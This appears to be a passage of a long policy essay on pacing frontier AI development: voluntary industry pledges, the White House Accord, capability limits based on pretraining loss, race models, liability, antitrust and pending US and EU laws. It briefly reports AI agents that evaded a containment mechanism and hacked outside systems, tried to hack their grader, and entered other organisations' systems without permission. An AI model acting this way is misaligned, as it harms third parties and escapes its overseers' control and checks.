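2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
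3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's main point was that the industry must slow down, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch. Huamani and Chan report that evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. A developer gives up some privacy this way, but this doesn't delay its next model. The slowdown comes in the second and third steps, which depend on other people. Outside access is connected to the slowdown, since no company would trust a rival's promise to slow down without some way to check it.

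Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that his company did not need to wait for new laws to address safety. OpenAI later promised to work on standards with other developers, with or without government support, and to slow down when necessary. It has not said publicly what would make slowing necessary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping its promise to slow down.

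Critics objected to different parts of the plan. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Huamani and Chan that the companies would control outside auditing until they settled and published the details. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the speed limit for everyone. Gomez has a commercial interest in opposing such a limit, because one agreed among the leaders could make it harder for a smaller company to catch up. But the leaders have commercial interests too, and a cartel can use safety as a pretext.

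AI companies found it harder to agree on a specific limit than to agree that there should be one. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would discover how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### The White House Accord

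On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence."

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should have:

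- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They should also stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

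The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord states that turning the measures into law later may make sense.

The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

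Much of what the companies promised was not new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that they already followed several of the recommended practices, and that these did not always work. For example, OpenAI had a mechanism for keeping its models off the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack got around it.

The layers that involve outsiders and the board could add more. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is not much use if executives can ignore it. They would find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to an independent committee of directors, if the committee is willing to act. But the companies do not have to publish what the auditors find, so customers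 and rivals may never learn whether the committee acted.

### How much could better safety work achieve by itself?

Gan estimates what would happen if the Accord led every developer to greatly increase its safety work. The estimate uses the race model described earlier, with three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each developer must spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety but can choose how much to spend on capability research.

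| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the developers race faster. Once safety researchers have removed much of the danger, another month of waiting removes less, so each developer is less willing to wait.

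Diminishing returns on computing power contribute more to this disappointing result than the faster race does. In the model, five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If capability research stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement.

The speedup in Gan's model may also be exaggerated. With 25% of computing power going to safety and 75% to capability research, developers have none left for serving customers. They lose nothing by this in the model, because they earn no revenue during the race, but a real company would need revenue to cover its expenses and would probably speed up less.

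A fall from 75% to 53.6% would still be very valuable. But the Accord sets no minimum for safety spending, so it does not require the fivefold increase that produces this fall. Gan also does not model the work of auditors and board committees, so these figures would not include the benefit if an auditor persuaded a board to stop a dangerous training run.

### A shared limit on capability

In November, Pachocki proposed addressing the speed of AI development by having developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and promise not to cross each limit until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

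To put this into practice, developers need a number that tracks capability. Pachocki suggests perplexity, combined with other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. They usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

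OpenAI's own figures, published with the proposal, show that the loss on a sample of the company's code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to under 0.8 for its newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to choosing between about 2.2 options instead of 2.7. Over this seemingly small drop, the models went from holding a conversation to solving open problems in mathematics.

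Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, and both matter a lot. Suppose that developers whose models are at 0.80 agree to stop at 0.75. They would reach the limit in about four months at OpenAI's pace of improvement since early 2026, but at its earlier pace they would have had more than two years. Until someone sets a number for the limit, there is no way to tell whether a company has kept the promise.

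People who study AI progress mostly welcomed the idea. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure to set limits on. Mowshowitz also supports publishing the figures, but points out that they cover only pretraining and are hard to compare between companies, because each company splits text into pieces in its own way and tests its models on different data.

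An outside evaluator could fix part of the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character. The gap left by the second stage of training would be harder to fix. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, so a limit on it would have treated them as equals, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

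Such a limit could even make things worse. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns. The first is that developers held back in pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, such as models learning to please whatever grades their work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did this when they tried to hack into their grader. The second is that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then leap ahead once the limit rises. These objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki also asked for other measurements.

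*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was Anthropic's formal reply, published on December 4. It included the company's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and said a complete pacing system would need to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Ten months after telling Time that stopping alone would not help, Kaplan was discussing with a rival how the two companies might slow down together. This fits the reason Anthropic gave for its February decision better than it fits the charge that the company simply wanted to go faster. But discussing a limit is easy, and Anthropic has not yet had to obey one.

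Fauchet (2026) doubts that voluntary limits would last, arguing in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that they reward whoever ignores them. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that fear a disaster enough can hold each other back as long as each quickly sees what the other is doing. Publishing loss figures would make this easier to see, because it reveals progress on models that are not yet for sale. It would not restrain a company that thinks the danger is small.

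### Did anything slow down?

AI companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, had both scored about 21%.

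Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR and found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's loss figures appear to show an even sharper acceleration. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for models released since GPT-3.5 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

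However, the acceleration is weak evidence of whether the companies kept their word. It began in February, seven months before they called for a slowdown, and few of the models in the data came out after September. Even those may have finished pretraining before the calls. A company that started to slow down in mid-September might not release a visibly less advanced model until 2027.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation than AI speeding up its own development. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz's reading of the figures fits the first part of this explanation. GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older,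 so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If gw is right, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, and observers could easily mistake the slowdown for a promise being kept.

The measurement could be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that it used little test data. Two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, do not show the same break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, the text they write while working through a problem. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text without being equally far ahead on long tasks.

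Even perfect measurements of AI progress would not show whether the promises slowed it, because that would also require knowing how fast the companies would have gone without them. Suppose OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.2 in early October but spent six more weeks on safety tests because of the September debate. The public would still have seen a more capable model less than three months after the last one. Altman promised only that progress would be slower than it could be, which data on actual progress alone cannot confirm or refute.

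Figures from inside the companies would be more useful. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July, two months before the calls. If the company repeated the measurement in 2027 and also reported how much computing power went into capability research, outsiders could see whether its priorities had changed. Embedded evaluators could check the figures. Until then, the public evidence is consistent with a small slowdown or none, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

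### Disclosure and outside access

The promises have had clearer effects on what outsiders know. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published a report on it. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. AI companies rarely share their loss figures, but OpenAI has now published nearly four years of them, although Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where it stands. Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve 12 days later.

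This exchange is a small example of the cooperation that Askell and colleagues hoped for. One company took a step that required some sacrifice, and a rival matched it without any law or penalty. The sacrifice was much smaller than delaying a model would be, though, and openness has its own risks. If the curves show that two companies are almost level, each may speed up, as some of the race models predict.

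Outside reviewers have also begun to contradict the companies that invite them in. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Material that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known from its published documents. But METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic remained free to release its next models the following month.

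## What would binding national rules change, and how could they fail?

A binding rule can force a company to act, which an outside review cannot. It applies to every competitor in a country at once, and officials can enforce it by imposing penalties or stopping the activity. Unlike a promise, it can therefore change what a company gains by racing.

### Why a company might want a rule against itself

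In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, two developers race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by holding back. Suppose the government fines any developer that races, and the fine is worth 1.5 on the same scale. A developer whose rival holds back now gets 3 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. A developer whose rival races gets 0 from holding back and −0.5 from racing. Both therefore hold back, nobody pays the fine, and each gets 3. Even a developer that cares only about profit should be willing to lobby for this fine, as long as its rival faces it too.

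A smaller fine can help in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a developer should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. A fine of 0.5 for racing lowers that threshold to 25%.

In practice, the fine would have to be very large. In Gan's race model, a developer that takes an extra month loses about 2.5% of its expected value because it is less likely to win. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, that is about $37 billion. If officials caught only one cheat in four, the fine would need to be four times as large. A regulator that cannot impose such fines needs the power to stop the activity.

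Some executives now ask for legal limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace the frontier as a whole. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

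Anthropic has also started to limit itself, but less strictly than the law Amodei wants would limit all developers. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. If each generation took 60 days to build its successor, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations in a year from about six to five, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to between two and three. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

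The collective-action explanation predicts the gap between 14 days and 90, since a company loses much less by waiting when its rivals wait too. But a company can also ask for a strict law because it doesn't expect Congress to pass one. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence that it means what it says, because it loses something now by delaying.

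Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This could work for practices that hurt a company less than losing a good researcher would. A long slowdown would hurt it far more, which may be why he wants Congress to require one.

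### Matching remedies to causes

Liability is the natural remedy when companies don't bear the cost of harming outsiders, because it makes them pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance can help by giving an insurer a reason to inspect the company before anything goes wrong. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% if racing developers take into account all the danger their own research creates. Liability would have that effect only if courts could make a developer pay for destroying its rivals' businesses, and a developer that had destroyed them would probably be bankrupt too. Even with liability, developers would still want to finish first.

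Limits on speed or computing power act directly on the commercial race. SB 27, which California legislators introduced in December 2026, combines two such limits, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill would cap the share of computing power that developers may use for frontier research and development. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a model, during which the developer could test and sell the model but not use it to automate research. The limits would start in April 2027 and cover only developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development.

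Limiting how fast developers race does not make them test more carefully. A developer could comply fully with SB 27 and still sell a model that helps criminals, so limiting the race would still leave harms that developers don't pay for.

Disclosure addresses hidden capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold each other back only if each soon notices when the other speeds up. Regulators also need disclosure, because they cannot restrict an AI model they don't know about. But disclosure alone gives a company no reason to slow down, and companies that discover they are nearly level may race harder. Disclosure is most useful for enforcing the other remedies.

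### Suing afterwards or setting rules beforehand

A government that wants companies to take account of harm can let victims sue after an accident or require precautions in advance. Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. It is also cheaper to run, since courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone.

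Rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would probably never sue, perhaps because the harm is spread over millions of people or takes years to appear. Both conditions fit the worst dangers from AI.

In the earlier example, the owners of a $400 billion company refuse a $10 billion safety measure because it would leave them $8 billion a year worse off. No penalty after a disaster could change their minds. But a law could require the measure and fine the company $9 billion for every year without it, which the company could pay because the disaster has not happened yet.

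The regulator would have to choose the right measure. If it required one that cost $30 billion a year but was worth only $25 billion to society, the rule would do more harm than good. Shavell therefore favours combining rules that set a minimum with liability that encourages companies with unusually dangerous activities to do more.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that liability works before a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of damage, and the court finds that the same carelessness had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion. The court could add $5 billion to the award, charging the company for the larger risk while it still has money. This works only if small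 accidents come first and judges can estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened.

American legislative proposals have varied in how much they rely on liability. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, several state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

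### The laws in force

Of the main laws passed so far, the European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic could owe up to about $2 billion.

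The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. It cannot stop the developer from training the model in California or using it there for research, so the power does little about a race inside American companies. The Act also sets no limit on how fast developers can build new models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law limits the speed of AI development or lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous. The original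 RAISE bill would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped the ban.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should publish safety frameworks.

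These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. However, a company that writes its own framework can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less. For example, it could replace "we will pause training if the model passes this test" with "we will consider appropriate measures", which is much harder to break. California's law could therefore make companies keep their promises but also make those promises vaguer.

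The reporting duties also have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A developer might not have to report a model that escaped from a test without deceiving anyone or causing such harm.

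No federal law requires developers to get frontier models approved. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December the administration had gone further in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They think a bill requiring approval before each release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does. Without such a law, the arrangement depends on the president, who could change his mind.

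### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. The table compares these proposals with the laws already passed.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Would it bind developers? | Does it limit speed? | Who could stop a model? |
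|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | No | The European Commission, within the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | No | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill proposed | Yes, but without federal safety standards | No | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | Yes, with approval before release | No | The federal government |
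| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, with federal safety standards | It lets the regulator set limits | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Yes, but without federal safety standards | No, though it covers some risks of automated research | A federal court |

Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the introduced version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. Trahan is still negotiating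 with Obernolte, who has not formally backed the revision.

People who wanted federal rules also disagreed about preemption, the overriding of state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft behind FRONTIER the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. A single national rule is simpler for companies and harder to escape by moving to another state. But if that rule is weak, preemption blocks stronger ones that states have passed or might pass.

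Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service) would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters in a race where companies use unreleased models to build better ones.

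The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much the developer puts into them, and could require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

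The act would let a regulator set a capability limit but would not set one itself. The regulator would need to choose a measure of capability, set a number and defend it in court, and developers disagree about the measure. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would start in September 2028. OpenAI could release about eight more flagship models before then at its recent pace of one every two and a half months.

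None of these bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

Anthropic says its draft law would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Hashim objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, who also criticised the FRONTIER draft, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price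 point." Developers would choose and pay their own evaluators while needing a good result from them.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from allowing its release. It would also stop states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

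This arrangement protects a company from an official with a grudge, which is a real concern for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. It also makes every developer harder to stop. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and the risks of automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Six weeks later Amodei asked for speed limits that the draft did not contain, so the October draft is a poor guide to what the company now supports.

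### Can companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Companies that want a slower race could in principle sign a contract without waiting for Congress, but American competition law is a serious obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they sell. For customers who want better models, an agreement to postpone them looks a lot like such a limit.

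Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court answered that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

Agreements between rivals deserve legal scrutiny because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of having conspired for years to avoid competing over pollution controls. If they all moved slowly, none would have to worry that a rival would offer cleaner cars. The carmakers settled the case.

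In his first essay on pacing, Amodei asked for a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs based their complaint on the executives' public statements, including the remarks about a waiver.

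Similar public statements do not prove that companies agreed to slow down, since each might do so for its own reasons. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak lawsuit may make companies' lawyers nervous about safety meetings.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about an antitrust exemption, and offered them the position, among others, that genuine, narrow safety cooperation can already be distinguished from a cartel under existing law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Whether companies need one probably depends on what they want to do. Exchanging test methods or reports of dangerous incidents doesn't obviously restrict what they sell, so it may need no exemption. Agreeing on the earliest release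 date for the next model does restrict it, and few companies would want to defend that agreement in court.

An antitrust exemption would permit cooperation but not require it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still gain by breaking the agreement unless it was an enforceable contract with large penalties, and a reckless company could refuse to sign. A law that requires every developer to wait avoids both problems, because obeying it does not involve an agreement with rivals. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for laws that restrict competition. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a delay that they might not be allowed to arrange themselves.

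A US waiver would not protect companies in Europe, and Constantin notes that they would have nobody there to ask for one. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions on request in 2004, and companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful.

### Would rules protect the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company gains if everyone has to stay where they are. Karpf agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry write it.

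Whether a limit helps the leader depends on its form. A fixed ceiling on capability lets others catch up, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait. If every company may improve by at most 10% a year, nobody can catch up without breaking the rule. A cap on the share of computing power used for research falls in between. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival could still do ten times as much research, but it could not extend its lead by moving chips from serving customers to research.

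The fixed cost of a rule also favours large companies. A $50 million audit is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as SB 27 does with its $1 billion threshold. But the exemption becomes dangerous if cheaper methods let a small company build a very capable model.

Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as rules that keep competitors out. A company that helps write its own law can ask for friendly auditors and a regulator who needs a judge's permission to act. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to distrust rules that leading companies design, but it is at least as good a reason to have independent rules as to have none.

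### What regulators do not know

A regulator can approve a dangerous model because it doesn't understand the model, or delay a safe one for months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to assess models before release is only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI, allows. The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But the institute also counts only about five frontier developers, and thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

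Some rules take much less expertise to enforce than others. To enforce a 60-day wait, an official has to know when a model was finished and what the company used it for. Certifying that the same model is safe would require solving a problem that its developers have not solved. The waiting period is cruder, though, because it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones. Evaluators embedded in the company would help enforce either rule because they could see what happens there, but they might come to depend on the company's goodwill if it chose or paid them.

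### Is innovation already underfunded?

Economists have long argued that markets produce too little innovation, because inventors keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth to others. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis (2024) apply this concern to AI regulation. If markets already produce too little innovation, a rule that makes it less profitable could worsen the shortfall.

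This is a strong objection to rules that burden ordinary AI products, such as a tool that helps a doctor read scans. It is weaker against a limit on the race between AI companies, because a company that finishes a month ahead of its rival may gain billions, while the public benefits only from getting the model a month earlier. Much of that gain is money the rival would otherwise have earned. A company can therefore invest too much in being first even if it invests too little in useful products.

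A limit still has a cost. Suppose advanced AI would bring Americans benefits worth $10 trillion a year, counting the lives that new medicines save. A three-month delay would then cost about $2.5 trillion. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is 10% would need the delay to remove less than 1% of the risk. If they thought the chance was 0.01%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

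### Would development move abroad?

Moving to a country with looser rules is harder than it was when Askell and colleagues warned about it in 2019, because a frontier developer now depends on enormous data centres. A government can also regulate what companies sell to its citizens, wherever they build it, as the EU already does.

A bigger worry is that foreign rivals would overtake American companies that stayed in the country and followed the rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of better American models, a method called distillation, and could also steal American models and algorithms. If American AI advanced more slowly, they would have less to copy.

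This reply is convincing if the follower copies most of its progress, but less so if it makes most of its own. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind and gets half of its progress from American work. If American progress halved, Chinese progress would fall to 75% of its old speed. The Chinese developer would then gain three months on the Americans every year and close the gap in under three years. National limits can therefore provide a limited amount of extra time even without an international agreement.

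### How a weak rule can lower safety

A legal minimum can lower safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a law firm or hospital, that adapts it. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist then adds to both, and the two share the revenue.

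In a simple invented example that leaves out performance, each point of safety brings in $20 million, which the developer and the specialist split equally. Adding $x$ points costs a company $x^2$ million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds 5 points, because a sixth would cost it $11 million and earn it only $10 million. The product ends up with 10 points.

Now the government requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 8 points. The product already has 10, but the developer responds to the rule by adding nothing and leaving the specialist to reach 8 alone. The developer's income falls from $100 million to $80 million, but it saves the $25 million it spent on safety, so it gains $5 million. The specialist has to spend $64 million instead of $25 million. It still makes a small profit, so it stays in business, but the product is less safe than before the rule.

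| Legal minimum | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $75 million | $75 million |
| Specialist must reach 8 | 8 | $80 million | $16 million |
| Developer must reach 8 | 13 | $66 million | $105 million |
| Developer must reach 10 and specialist 20 | 20 | $100 million | $100 million |

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one minimum will backfire in this way whenever costs rise with the square of investment, as in the example, and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. They find that a minimum backfires only if it is no higher than the safety level the market would have reached anyway, and never if it applies to the developer alone.

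In the last row of the table, both companies earn more because of the rule. Without it, each invests too little because the other receives half of the revenue from its work. With the rule, each can invest more, knowing that the other must do the same. Racing developers might want a common rule for the same reason, although the companies here are partners, not competitors.

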